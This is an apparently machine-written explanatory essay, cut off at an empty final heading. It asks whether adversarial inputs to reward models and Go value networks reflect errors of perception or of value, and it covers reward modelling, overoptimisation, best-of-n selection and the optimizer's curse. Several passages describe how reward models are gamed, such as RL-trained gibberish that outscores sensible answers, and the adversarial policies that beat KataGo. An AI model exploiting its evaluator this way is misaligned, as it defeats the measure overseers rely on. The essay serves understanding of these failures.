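# Adversarial inputs to learned reward models and value networks, and whether the error is one of perception or of value

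## What learned evaluators are and how a judgement can go wrong

A learned evaluator is a trained neural network whose output is used to measure how good something is. Chatbot developers use one kind, the reward model, to score answers while training a language model. Go and chess programs use another, the value network, to estimate from a board position how the game will end. In both cases, a separate process, either a training algorithm or a search through possible moves, looks for whatever the network scores highly.

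Neural networks cope badly with that kind of search. An adversarial input is an input, found by search, that makes a network give an output its makers would call badly wrong. The best-known examples come from image classifiers, networks that assign a photograph to a category such as "bird" or "bicycle". A change in the pixels too slight for a person to notice can change the classifier's answer. Evaluators have adversarial inputs too. When a classifier is fooled, people usually say that the system misperceived the picture but was still trying to achieve the same thing. That description may not apply when the fooled part is itself the measure of goodness. The system may have misread the input, or it may have read the input correctly and put the wrong value on it.

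### Probability and utility

The distinction comes from decision theory, the mathematical study of choice. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, traces it to *The Port Royal Logic* of 1662, which told its readers to weigh a good or an evil together with the chance of its happening, and finds the first quantitative version in Frank Ramsey's *Truth and Probability* of 1931. The textbook agent of today has a utility function U, which gives a number to every outcome, and a probability P for each outcome given an action a and the evidence e that the agent has observed. It picks the action with the highest expected utility:

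EU(a) = Σₒ P(o | a, e) × U(o)

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern later proved that anyone whose preferences among gambles meet a few conditions of consistency chooses as if by this formula, for some U. One condition is transitivity: whoever prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. (An agent that breaks it may be open to a money pump, a series of trades, each acceptable to the agent, that leaves it with what it started with minus a payment.)

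Suppose a machine sorts wild mushrooms from photographs. Packing an edible mushroom is worth 1, packing a poisonous one is worth −100, and discarding either is worth 0. Shown a death cap, the machine's classifier puts the probability of poison at 0.9. Packing it then has an expected utility of 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−100) = −89.9, so the machine discards it. If someone tampers with the pixels and the probability drops to 0.001, the expected utility of packing becomes 0.999 × 1 + 0.001 × (−100) = 0.899, and the machine packs the death cap. This is misperception, an error about the facts that leaves the ranking of outcomes unchanged. The utilities are the same in both calculations, so correcting the probability is enough to correct the choice.

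Suppose instead that the classifier correctly gives 0.9, but a typist entered +100 instead of −100. Packing now scores 0.1 + 90 = 90.1, so the death cap goes in the box again. Better information about the mushroom would not help, because certainty that it is poisonous would raise the score to 100. This is misvaluation, an error in how good something is taken to be even though it has been correctly identified.

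A learned evaluator may not be divided in this way. If a single network replaced the classifier and the table of utilities, taking a photograph and putting out a score for packing, a tampered picture might move that score from −89.9 to 0.899, and there would be no separate figure for poison to inspect. A factorisation is a split of an evaluator into a part that describes the input and a part that assigns value to the description. Older chess programs were built with one. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, describe how Stockfish, then a champion program, listed hand-designed features of a position, such as pawn structure and king safety, multiplied each by a weight and added up the results. Miscounting the pawns would be an error of perception, while a bad weight on pawns would be an error of value.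 Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, built a reward model along the same lines, with features extracted from a language model. The split is less clean there than in chess, because one of the features responds to "ethical considerations", including respect and responsible communication, and a description in those terms already contains a good deal of evaluation.

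### Reward models

Nobody knows how to write a formula for a good answer to an open question. Comparisons are easier to collect, so developers show a judge, either a person or, often, another AI model, two responses to the same prompt and record which one the judge prefers. A preference model is a network that predicts which of two responses a judge would prefer. If it scores each response separately, it is also a reward model. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), a project to improve a commercial chatbot, trained one network that scores single responses and another that reads two together. It used the single scores to guide training and both networks to compare finished models. The division is a practical one, because a network that needs a pair cannot score a single response, as *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling* (2026) points out.

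Physically, a reward model is usually a language model with its last layer swapped for one that puts out a single number, r. The standard way to train it rests on a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(y₁) − r(y₂)), where σ(d) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d))

Equal scores give a probability of one half. A gap of 1 gives 0.73, and a gap of 3 gives 0.95.

*Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of a student who asks how to answer a professor's email about a late assignment. One response suggests an apology, an explanation and a new date. The other advises the student to say they were busy, and adds that professors have to deal with it. The judge prefers the polite response. If the network initially scores the polite response 0.2 and the blunt one 0.5, the formula turns the gap of −0.3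 into a probability of 0.43 that the judge prefers the polite one. Training reduces the loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the judge's actual choice. Here the loss is 0.85. The training algorithm adjusts the network's parameters so that the polite score rises relative to the blunt one. Once the scores reach 2 and −1, the probability is 0.95 and the loss is 0.05. Developers repeat this over a large set of comparisons and hope that the scores will also predict preferences between responses no judge has read.

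The formula uses only the difference between scores. Lambert notes that adding 100 to every score leaves every predicted preference unchanged, so a score of 2 means nothing on its own. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, therefore treats the score as a proxy fitted to comparisons, not as an absolute measure of utility.

The Bradley–Terry formula can also be derived from a model of noisy perception. In this model, the judge perceives the worth of each response plus some random error, and picks whichever comes out higher. If the errors follow a particular bell-like curve (the Gumbel distribution), the result is exactly the Bradley–Terry formula. Zeng and colleagues mention that psychologists first used models of this family to describe how people tell perceptual stimuli apart. The same equation can thus describe someone judging which of two lights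 is brighter or which of two letters is more courteous, and it doesn't show whether the judge is reporting a fact or expressing a preference.

One main use of a reward model is in reinforcement learning. The policy (the part of a system that chooses actions, here the language model being trained) writes a response, the reward model scores it, and the algorithm makes high-scoring responses more probable. Developers normally subtract a penalty proportional to the KL divergence, which measures how far the policy's output distribution has moved from the original one. Training then maximises the average score minus β times the divergence, where β sets the strength of the penalty. In the exact solution to this problem, each response's new probability is proportional to its old probability times e^(r/β), where r is its score. If one response scores 3 points above another, its relative probability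 is multiplied by about 20 when β is 1, and by more than three million when β is 0.2. The increase is the same even if the 3-point difference is the reward model's error.

The other use is best-of-n selection. The language model writes n responses, the reward model scores them, and the user gets the one with the highest score. The language model does not change. Increasing n by adding responses can raise the top score but not lower it, and some of the gain comes from picking responses that the reward model happens to overrate. Researchers distinguish the proxy score, which comes from the evaluator used for optimisation, from the gold score, which comes from the standard that evaluator was meant to match. Overoptimisation is the stage at which more optimisation raises the proxy score while the gold score falls.

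### Value networks and tree search

The word "value" has two meanings in this literature, and Lambert complains that papers do not always distinguish them. In ethics a value is a principle, while in reinforcement learning it is a numerical estimate of future reward. A value network, which forecasts the eventual result from a position or state, has values only in the second sense.

AlphaZero, which Silver and colleagues at DeepMind built to play chess, shogi and Go, is the standard example. Its network has two outputs, which later work calls the policy head and the value head (*Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, 2021). The policy head gives a probability for each possible move. The value head gives a number v between −1 and +1, which estimates the expected result. AlphaZero starts with random parameters and plays against itself. At the end of each game the rules determine the result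 z, which is +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss, and training reduces the squared difference (z − v)² for positions from that game. If the value head forecasts 0.6 for a player who goes on to lose, the squared error is (−1 − 0.6)² = 2.56, whereas a forecast of −0.6 would have given 0.16. Training uses no human opinions about which positions are good. The drawback is that data are sparse, because a whole game yields only one noisy result. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2019) makes this point about the training process that KataGo, Wu's open-source Go program, inherited from AlphaZero.

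To choose a move, these programs run a tree search. The tree begins with the current position, and each pass walks down from there through moves already examined until it reaches a position not yet in the tree. The program adds that position, gets a forecast for it from the value head, and folds the forecast into the average for every move along the path. At each step down, KataGo takes the move c with the largest value of

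V(c) + 1.1 × P(c) × √N / (1 + N(c))

V(c) is the average forecast below that move, P(c) is the policy head's probability for it, N(c) is the number of earlier passes through it, and N is the total number of passes through all the moves at that point. Suppose that after 100 passes, move A has had 90, with an average of 0.55 and a policy probability of 0.6. Move B has had the other 10, with an average of 0.50 and a probability of 0.2. A scores about 0.62 and B scores 0.70, so the next pass explores B although its average is lower. When time runs out, the program typically plays the move with the most passes.

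Averaging over many positions reduces the effect of a single bad forecast. It helps much less if the value head makes the same mistake about a whole family of positions, because each one adds the same error to the average.

### How an adversarial input is found

One way to find adversarial inputs is to adapt the calculation used in training, which finds the small change in each parameter that would lower the loss. The online essay *Ironing Out the Squiggles* explains that the same calculation works on the input. The attacker holds the parameters fixed, computes which way to nudge each pixel to raise the loss, takes a small step, and repeats. To attack an evaluator, the attacker raises the score instead. Text does not allow such small steps, because there is nothing halfway between one word and the next, and an attacker may have no access to the network's parameters anyway. The alternative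 is to train an attacker by trial and reward. Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, trained a language model to attack a reward model using only the scores it returned, and the resulting gibberish outscored sensible answers. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an opponent through repeated games against a fixed copy of KataGo. The attack on reward models is uncomfortably close to ordinary chatbot training. Both use reinforcement learning against a reward model, but the attack removes the KL penalty and scrambles the attacker's sentences into nonsense before scoring.

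### Three kinds of standard

A search of this sort finds an input with an extreme output, but it cannot show that the output is wrong. Judging that requires a standard, and the source of that standard depends on what the evaluator is for.

A value network forecasts a fact, such as who will win a game, so its forecasts can be checked against results. In the games that Wang and colleagues studied, KataGo's value head typically gave it a better than 99% chance of winning until shortly before the end, often until one move before it lost a large group of stones. A single loss would be consistent with a 99% forecast, but the adversary won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings. The forecasts may have been right for the games against itself that KataGo learned from, but that is a claim about a different set of games, and it too can be tested by playing them. The rules,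 rather than the network, determine what a win is worth, so on the face of it this is the same kind of error as the mushroom machine with a bad probability.

A reward model is trained to imitate a judge, so its errors are measured against what the judge would have said. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes the aim as approximating human preferences, since nobody observes a true reward behind them. Developers can check whether the model matches the judge by showing the judge the gibberish. It is harder to check whether the judge was right, because some comparisons have no correct answer. Lambert contrasts the question of who is president of the United States, which has a correct answer, with the choice between two chatbots' poems about an optimistic goldfish, which has none in that sense. Even when there is a correct answer, a judge may believe a confident falsehood,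 and a reward model that accurately copies the verdict will repeat the mistake. The judge is also usually many people, and the same survey warns that pooling their comparisons does not recover a neutral human preference, because the resulting score depends partly on who did the labelling and how the developers combined the labels.

The remaining possibility is that the evaluator constitutes the agent's own values. Such an agent ranks its plans by a learned network, with no table of utilities behind the network and no judge whose verdict it is trying to predict. *Ironing Out the Squiggles* warns that a function that is right about whether an action looks good on nearly all natural inputs may behave very differently when it drives an enormous search through unnatural ones. But "right" is harder to define for this kind of agent. The designers may be appalled by the top-ranked plan, but their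 reaction is a standard for the agent only if the agent's values refer to it in some way, and philosophers and AI researchers disagree about whether such an agent can be mistaken about value at all. People may be in a similar position, and a commenter on the essay worries that human values, as brains implement them, already have adversarial examples.

The same trained network can move from one case to another without any change in its parameters. For example, engineers can train a reward model to imitate paid raters and then use it as the final measure by which an agent chooses its plans. An input that fools the model gets the same score in both uses. In which of these cases is a fooled evaluator mistaken about the world, and in which is it mistaken about value?

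## Arguments over whether a learned value function can be mistaken

A fooled evaluator's scores alone cannot show whether it is mistaken about the world or about value, and people disagree about what else an argument for either answer should rely on.

### One score, many splits

Take the single network from the mushroom example, which scores a death cap at −89.9 in an ordinary picture and at 0.899 in a tampered one. To call the second score a misperception, one has to write the network's score r for a photograph x as

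r(x) = u(p(x))

where p is the describing part of a factorisation and u is the part that assigns value. The trouble is that many different pairs of p and u give exactly the same scores.

| Output of p for the tampered picture | What u does with it | Where the error falls |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of poison 0.001 | Computes 1 − 101 × 0.001 = 0.899 | In p |
| Probability of poison 0.9, faint speckle present | Gives 0.899 to anything with the speckle | In u |
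| The photograph, unchanged | Does all the work of the network | In u |
| The number 0.899 | Copies it | In p |

The formula in the top row is a neater form of the earlier expected utility. The bottom two rows are trivial and apply to every network. If p passes the photograph along unchanged, no information is lost, so the network perceives perfectly and all its errors are errors of value. If p is the entire network, its values are perfect and all its errors are misperceptions of how good things are. The top two rows are more serious rivals. In one, the network fails to detect the poison, while in the other it detects the poison but a speckle overrides it. These two cases can't be distinguished from the network's scores alone, however many are collected.

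Decision theory has a version of this problem that concerns choices. Leonard Savage proved in 1954 that an agent whose preferences meet certain conditions behaves as if it had one particular set of probabilities. His result assumes that an outcome is worth the same whatever else is true. Without that assumption, different combinations of probabilities and utilities can produce the same choices. Suppose two machines each gain 1 for packing an edible mushroom. The first loses 100 for packing a poisonous one and gives a death cap a 0.9 probability of being poisonous. The second loses 900 but always puts the odds of poison at one ninth of the first machine's, so it gives the same death cap a probability of 0.5. Packing it scores −89.9 for the first machine and −449.5 for the second, so both discard it. They will agree about every other mushroom too, because the lower odds exactly cancel the greater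 loss.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved a similar result about whole agents in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. An agent's behaviour does not determine a unique split into a planning method and a reward, and a preference for simple splits does not identify the true one. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the observer has to add "normative" assumptions, which observation alone cannot supply.

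The split becomes less arbitrary if p must also be useful for prediction. A description of a mushroom should help predict the colour of its spores or what a laboratory will find in it. The number 0.899 is useless for that. The raw photograph does contain the information, but a further network would have to do all the describing. The requirement therefore counts against both trivial rows, though only by degree, since there is no agreed minimum of usefulness.

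Another requirement is that p be calibrated, so that among many pictures to which it assigns a 0.9 probability of poison, about nine in ten should show poisonous mushrooms. A laboratory could use this test to distinguish the two machines that always make the same choices, because the second machine's 0.5 is too low. But the test works only if everyone accepts that the number is meant as a probability of poison, and someone who regards it as an arbitrary internal quantity can reject the test.

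Another test is to give the network the facts by attaching the laboratory report to the photograph. If the score falls towards −100, the network already assigned poison a low value and lacked only the information. If it stays at 0.899, the speckle explanation is more plausible. But a network trained only on photographs cannot process a report, and one that accepts text might misinterpret it. The demand for prediction therefore returns, because before drawing any conclusion about the network's values, the tester needs separate evidence that it processed the report correctly, such as a correct answer to another question about the toxin.

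### Where a value function stops making sense

These demands all depend on there being a right score. In 2018 Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI safety, argued that human values probably have adversarial examples, as machine learning systems do. An AI that tried in good faith to find out what people most want might in effect be searching for these examples, and might find a moral argument that was wrong but extremely persuasive.

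A reader asked what it could mean for a value system to be mistaken. People say that an image classifier is wrong when its answer differs from theirs or from the truth. But a person's value system seems to be the ground truth, and it can hardly differ from itself. It could fail to match an objective morality, if one exists, but then AI developers should presumably aim for objective morality rather than anyone's values.

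Dai had no formal answer, but his intuition was that value functions probably make sense only in a small region of possibilities and behave randomly outside it, and that it doesn't seem right to treat the random part as someone's real values and maximise it.

The reader objected that, faced with two completely alien situations, they expected to be indifferent between them, not to rank them at random. The reader also argued that any basic value is arbitrary in the sense that no further reason supports it, so randomness is no objection. Dai replied that values about familiar situations, learned in childhood, still seem less arbitrary than a value caused by a cosmic ray hitting someone's brain, and that random extrapolations seem more like the second kind.

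Dai partly conceded the point about indifference, suggesting that values may apply to high-level mental models and not directly to physical reality. In a sufficiently alien situation, the model-building would then break down and no evaluation would take place. Dai then suggested that the model-building also has adversarial examples, and that many ineffective charities might be among them, because they exploit the part of the brain that judges how much an action helps others. This is an ordinary case of misperception, since the donor wants to help but is wrong about how much the donation helps.

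Dai's original answer is more radical because it allows for an evaluator that has neither misperceived nor misvalued anything. Its score may be neither right nor wrong because the value is undefined at that point, as 1/x is undefined at zero. A person can decline to answer in such a case, but the usual neural network has no output for declining. It gives a number for television static just as it does for a mushroom, and nothing about the number distinguishes the two.

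The three diagnoses also call for different remedies. Correcting a misperception requires a better description, while correcting a misvaluation requires different weights on what the description contains. If the value is undefined, there is no correct score to train towards, so the sensible course is to keep the search out of that region or to work out by further reflection what the value there ought to be. The weak point is that Dai gave no rule for finding where a value function stops making sense, and without one it is too easy to declare any unwelcome preference undefined.

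### Features that really do predict the label

So far the speckle has been an invention. The best evidence that networks do respond to such things comes from image classifiers, and from an experiment by Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. They define a feature as any function f that turns an input into a number, such as how furry an image is. With two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if it correlates with the label:

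E[y × f(x)] ≥ ρ, for some ρ > 0

It is robustly useful if it still correlates after an attacker has made the most damaging change δ from a permitted set Δ:

E[min over δ in Δ of y × f(x + δ)] ≥ γ, for some γ > 0

Suppose an animal's outline scores 1 for dogs and −1 for cats, and a slight change to the pixels can shift that score by only 0.1. A dog's outline would still score at least 0.9, which correctly indicates a dog. Suppose a faint texture also scores 1 for dogs and −1 for cats, but the same slight change can shift its score by 3. A dog's texture could then score −2, which indicates a cat. Both features work equally well on unaltered photographs, so nothing in ordinary training favors one over the other.

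Ilyas and colleagues tested whether real classifiers use features like the texture. They took CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and altered each training picture slightly until a standard classifier put it in a different class, then labelled it as that class. To a person, the altered pictures look ordinary but have the wrong labels. They trained a new classifier on only these pictures and tested it on unaltered, correctly labelled photographs. It got 63.3% right when they had chosen the false labels at random, and 43.7% when they had given each picture the label of the next class in order. Normal training gives 95.3%, and guessing gives 10%.

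The 43.7% is the more surprising figure, because in that version everything a person could see in the pictures pointed to the wrong class. The faint patterns added by the attack must therefore have carried real information about what dogs or aeroplanes look like. Ilyas and colleagues conclude that adversarial examples are "a fundamentally *human* phenomenon", since training a classifier doesn't favour features people can see, such as a tail, over equally predictive patterns they can't.

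If evaluators work in the same way, a fooled evaluator may have registered its input correctly and responded to the wrong feature. Suppose the judges who supply the comparisons prefer accurate answers, and accurate answers tend to come in numbered steps. The reward model learns to give numbered steps high scores, and an attacker sends it nonsense in numbered steps. The steps really are there, but a model that imitates a judge uses them only as evidence of what the judge would say. Its mistake is therefore one of fact, like that of a shopper who trusts a forged label. The error can be called misvaluation only if the network constitutes the agent's own values. In that case the agent values numbered steps for themselves, and its response is wrong only by someone else's standard.

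*A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) introduced six comments on the experiment that the online journal *Distill* had commissioned. Two of the commenters, Preetum Nakkiran and Gabriel Goh, were sceptical at first but independently reproduced the main result, and the debate was over what it meant.

*Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (Nakkiran, 2019) shows that some adversarial inputs exploit accidents of one network's training. Nakkiran built an attack that searches for pictures that fool one classifier but not ten others trained identically from different random starting points. These pictures fooled a newly trained classifier 0.8% of the time, compared with 52.1% for ordinary attacks. A classifier trained on them with their false labels scored 2.5% on the real task, so the attack had added nothing useful to them.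 Nakkiran also made a toy problem in which pictures are all black or all white, with a little pixel noise and 10% of the labels wrong. A simple classifier can withstand changes of up to 0.9 per pixel on this problem, but a large network trained until it also fitted the wrong labels was fooled by a change of 0.01.

In *Robust Feature Leakage* (2019), Goh tested the design for leaks by training a linear classifier on only the robust features of the mislabelled images, which should have been useless. The classifier reached 23.5% accuracy on the random-label version, so some visible information had leaked into that version. On the version that shifted each class by one, it reached 6.81%, which is worse than guessing, and Goh judged that result more reliable.

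Goh's other comment, *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features* (2019), criticised the definition of such features. A mixture of a useful, robust feature and a fragile one that predicts nothing can count as useful and non-robust, even though an attack on it works entirely through the useless part. That is more like noise in a signal than caring about the wrong thing. Nakkiran called the definition vacuous, since for every robust feature there is a non-robust one that agrees with it on all the natural data. This is the factorisation problem again, because data from ordinary cases cannot distinguish between functions that differ only on unusual inputs.

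*Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data* (Wallace, 2019) showed that the result also holds with unaltered pictures. Wallace trained a classifier briefly, to 63.1% accuracy, kept only the training pictures it got wrong, and labelled them with its wrong answers. A new classifier trained on those 18,768 mislabelled pictures reached 49.7% accuracy on the real task. Wallace's explanation is that a trained model's answers carry information about the model, even when they are all false.

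In *Discussion and Author Responses* (2019), Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues accepted most of this. They said they had meant only that fixing the bugs would leave the useful, fragile features in place, not that adversarial examples are never bugs. They replied to Wallace that what he called copying a model was copying its features, which could not have worked if those features had been useless on real pictures. They added that Goh's blended features could not explain the 43.7%, because a classifier trained on them would have attached the visible part to the wrong class. That seems right, and it still allows for both kinds of adversarial input.

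*Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (Crawford, Khanna and colleagues, 2026) proposed a way to sort adversarial pictures. The method trains four more copies of the attacked classifier from different random starting points and measures how far the attack moves the copies' average answer, as a fraction of the usual distance between real pictures of the two classes. A figure near 1 means that the copies respond as if the class had really changed, while a figure near 0 means that the attack has exploited a quirk of one network. Weak attacks on ordinary classifiers often exploited quirks, while stronger ones mostly changed predictive features. When the random crops, rotations and colour changes used in training were applied, about 86% of the pictures that exploited quirks went back to their correct class, whereas about 95% of ordinary attack pictures kept the false one.

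The same method would work on evaluators and would roughly mark the boundary of Dai's undefined region. If several reward models trained on the same comparisons give an input very different scores, the comparisons do not determine its value. Agreement is harder to interpret, because models with the same architecture may make the same guess where the comparisons provide no information.

Researchers also dispute whether non-robust features count as features at all. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) used them to train networks on other tasks, such as filling in hidden patches of an image or removing noise from it. They then measured how well the networks classified images, as a fraction of the performance achieved with ordinary images. On CIFAR-10, the worst result across four training methods was 0.791 for robust features and 0.307 for non-robust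 features. The non-robust features look like shortcuts to the label, and if a description must also serve for prediction, they have a weak claim to a place in p.

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, give an account that sounds much more like misperception. Networks often represent more features than they have dimensions. This is called superposition, and it makes the features overlap. Raising feature i by aᵢ adds a false reading of aᵢ times their overlap to feature j. Suppose a target feature overlaps by 0.1 with each of 50 others. An attacker who raises all 50 by 0.1 adds 50 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.5 to the target, although nothing in the picture corresponds to it. In small artificial networks that represent 100 features with 20 units, Gorton and Lewis found that more overlap made the networks easier to attack, and that training on attacks reduced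 the overlap. In a real image network, they could test only whether training on attacks reduced the overlap.

The two accounts may be compatible. In *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, Elimadi (2026) gave the same sort of artificial network 30 strong features and 70 weak ones. Training on attacks made the network drop exactly the weak ones, which left fewer features to overlap. But Elimadi had made those features fragile by making them weak, and the network only had to reproduce its input, so it had no label or value to get wrong. If this result carries over to evaluators, one attack could involve both a false reading and a feature that the evaluator's makers would rather it ignored.

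### What would make a desire wrong

Philosophers have argued for much longer about whether a desire can be mistaken. Elizabeth Anscombe, in *Intention* (1957), describes a man shopping from a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. If the detective's record does not match the basket, the mistake is in the record, but if the shopping list does not match, the mistake is in what the man bought. If he bought margarine instead of butter, he could not correct the mistake by changing the word on the list. Later philosophers call this difference "direction of fit", meaning that beliefs are supposed to fit the world, while desires are for making the world fit them.

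In *The Humean Theory of Motivation* (1987), Michael Smith distinguishes beliefs from desires by what happens to them when a person perceives that something is not so. A belief that it is so tends to disappear, while a desire that it be so tends to persist and disposes the person to bring it about.

While developers fit a reward model to the judges' comparisons, it is like the detective's record, and a mismatch means that the model needs correcting. Once they freeze it and train a chatbot against it, a mismatch means that the chatbot needs correcting. The network is the same in both stages, so its direction of fit seems to depend on how it is used. Smith's version also has trouble with frozen networks, because no input changes their parameters. By that test, a Go program's frozen value head would have no beliefs, even while it forecasts the result of a game.

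David Lewis argued in *Desire as Belief* (1988) that standard decision theory conflicts with the view that desires are beliefs about what is good. Suppose V(A) is how much an agent wants A, and G is the claim that A would be good. In its simplest form, the view is that V(A) = P(G), however the agent's beliefs change. A compact version of the conflict starts with V(A) and P(G) both at 0.5, and a probability of 0.75 that at least one of A and G is true. When the agent learns that at least one of them is true, P(G) rises to 0.5 / 0.75, or about 0.67. But V(A) is an average over the ways A could come true, and the news doesn't change their relative probabilities, so V(A) stays at 0.5 and no longer equals P(G).

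Philosophers have avoided the result, for example by switching to a causal decision theory or by letting what counts as good depend on the agent's state of mind. The result does not apply to value networks. The chance of winning after a move is P(win | A), the conditional probability of an event that the rules define. Neither it nor V(A) changes when the agent learns that at least one of A and the win is true. A score can therefore be a belief about what an option leads to, but treating it as the probability that the option is good requires further argument.

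Another group of philosophers compares desire to perception. Dennis Stampe holds in *The Authority of Desire* (1987) that wanting something involves its seeming good, much as a stick in water seems bent. Graham Oddie defends a related view in *Value, Reality, and Desire* (2005). Such seemings can be illusions, and they can persist after we know better, as a craving for a cigarette can persist after the decision to quit. If these philosophers are right, misvaluation is a kind of misperception, and the bottom row of the table, with its perception of goodness, is more plausible than it first appears. But an illusion has to misrepresent something. A reward model can misrepresent the judge's verdict, but on this theory an evaluator that constitutes the agent's own values can be mistaken only if goodness exists independently of it, which is what the reader who questioned Dai doubted.

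Ideal-advisor accounts try to find the standard for an agent's values within the agent. Peter Railton's *Moral Realism* (1986) describes Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill and craves milk, unaware that he is dehydrated and that milk will make him worse. A version of Lonnie who fully understood his condition would want him to drink clear fluids, and Railton takes that as the measure of what is good for him. On this account, a value system can be mistaken by its own standard, without appeal to an objective morality, because what it ranks highly now may differ from what it would rank highly if it were better informed.

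David Velleman pointed out in 1988 that "full information" does not pick out one response, because the same facts can move people differently depending on whether they are presented in a table or in a vivid film. Connie Rosati objected in 1995 that a person who had taken in everything relevant might have changed too much to speak for the original person. Velleman's problem is worse for learned evaluators, because a search through the true reports that could be attached to an input may find a wording that pushes the score wherever the searcher likes. The evaluator's advice then comes from an adversarial input, even though every sentence in that input is true.

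### Tests for the evidence

One test of whether a learned value function can be mistaken is whether something other than its own output determines the right score, such as game results or judges' verdicts. Without such a standard, a strange score is not yet an error of any kind.

Another test is to give the model the facts, as with the stapled laboratory report, and see whether its score changes. If the score moves towards what the standard requires, that is evidence of misperception. Because wording can affect the result, the tester should choose several plain versions in advance, none of them found by searching for wording that moves the score.

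The remaining test is to locate the fault. If a network contains a description that it also uses for other predictions, an experimenter can correct the faulty part of that description and leave the rest alone. In the mushroom machine, this means changing the probability from 0.001 back to 0.9. If the score then returns to −89.9, the error was in the description. If the probability was 0.9 all along and the score was still 0.899, the error was in how the machine used that probability.

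The tests sometimes give different results. A Go network's parameters do not change during play, so its forecast for a position stays the same however many games it loses from there. If we judged only by whether the network revises its forecast, we might conclude that it is attached to the position, but the lost games show that the forecast is false.

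## Optimising against an imperfect evaluator: theory and controlled experiments

A Go network's false forecast about a position does no harm until play reaches that position. Choosing the option with the highest score makes this more likely, even when nobody intends an attack, because the highest of many scores tends to be too high. This tendency grows with the number of options.

### The optimizer's curse

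Suppose a publisher scores 100 equally good manuscripts. Each has a true value of 0, and each score is that value plus a random error drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The scores are right on average, but the highest of the 100 is typically about 2.5, so the publisher expects 2.5 from the chosen manuscript and gets 0.

*The optimizer's curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) named this effect and showed that the chosen option disappoints on average even when every estimate is unbiased. Its example, quoted in the online entry *Optimizer's curse*, has three equally good options and an expected disappointment of 0.85.

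The curse is milder when the options really differ. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026), which studies language models that propose changes to themselves and keep the change that tests best, uses a formula related to one from animal breeding. Let σ be the standard deviation of the scores, h² the share of their variance that reflects real differences, and κ the expected maximum of that many standard normal draws. If the test data are fresh, the top score overstates its option by

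(1 − h²) × σ × κ

If the manuscripts' true values also vary with a standard deviation of 1, the scores have a standard deviation of about 1.41, and half their variance comes from differences in true value. The top score among 100 is then about 3.55 on average, and the manuscript behind it is worth about 1.77. The score is too high by about 1.77, but the publisher still has a much better manuscript than a random pick would have given. This sort of error inflates the winning score but doesn't make selection harmful.

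Smith and Winkler propose a Bayesian remedy that combines the score with what one expected beforehand. In the example, this means halving every score, which corrects the forecast but still ranks the same manuscript first. The choice changes only if some scores are noisier than others. A score of 3 with an error variance of 1 shrinks to 1.5, while a score of 2 with an error variance of 0.25 shrinks only to 1.6, so the second manuscript should be chosen.

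### Best-of-n selection

Best-of-n selection does to a chatbot's answers what the publisher does to manuscripts. To see how hard it pushes, rank all the answers the language model might give by their proxy score, and let u be the share of them that score below a particular answer. For a single random answer, every u between 0 and 1 is equally likely. For the winner among n answers, the density at u is n × uⁿ⁻¹, which piles up near 1. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of that density, which works out at

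KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

For n = 16 this is 2.77 − 0.94, or about 1.84 nats (the unit used with natural logarithms). For n = 60,000 it is still only about 10 nats, so best-of-n covers little distance even with a lot of sampling.

*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proved that the formula, which researchers had often treated as exact, is an upper bound on the divergence. The bound is close to the true value when the model is unlikely to produce the same answer twice among the n, as with long free text. It is a poor estimate when there are few possible answers. If a model says "yes" or "no" with equal probability and the evaluator prefers "yes", best-of-16 almost always returns "yes", and the true divergence is about 0.69, the natural logarithm of 2. The divergence can't exceed that however large n becomes, but the formula's value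 grows without limit.

The density also shows which part of the evaluator matters. At n = 64, nearly half of all winners come from the top 1% of scores. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, write Q(u) for the average gold score of answers at rank u, so that the average gold score of the winner is

V(n) = ∫ Q(u) × n × uⁿ⁻¹ du, with u running from 0 to 1

In best-of-n sampling, the expected true quality of the chosen answer can fall as n grows only if, over some range of reward-model scores, higher-scored answers are worse on average. A reward model can rank ordinary answers well and still have this fault in the top 1% of its scores, where it would hardly affect the average accuracy that benchmarks report.

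Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, treat the same problem as a contest between right and wrong answers. Suppose that both groups have normally distributed scores and that right answers score higher on average. Going from one sample to two then improves accuracy. But if the wrong answers' scores vary more, the highest score of all will eventually belong to a wrong answer. The rough crossover is at

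n* = exp((μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²))

where μ and σ are the means and standard deviations for correct (c) and wrong (w) answers. If right answers lead by 1 and the standard deviations are 1 and 1.5, the crossover comes at about 7 samples. If the wrong answers' standard deviation is 1.25, it comes at about 3,000. Two evaluators that look much alike in a test of pairwise accuracy can therefore tolerate very different amounts of search.

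### Errors with heavy tails

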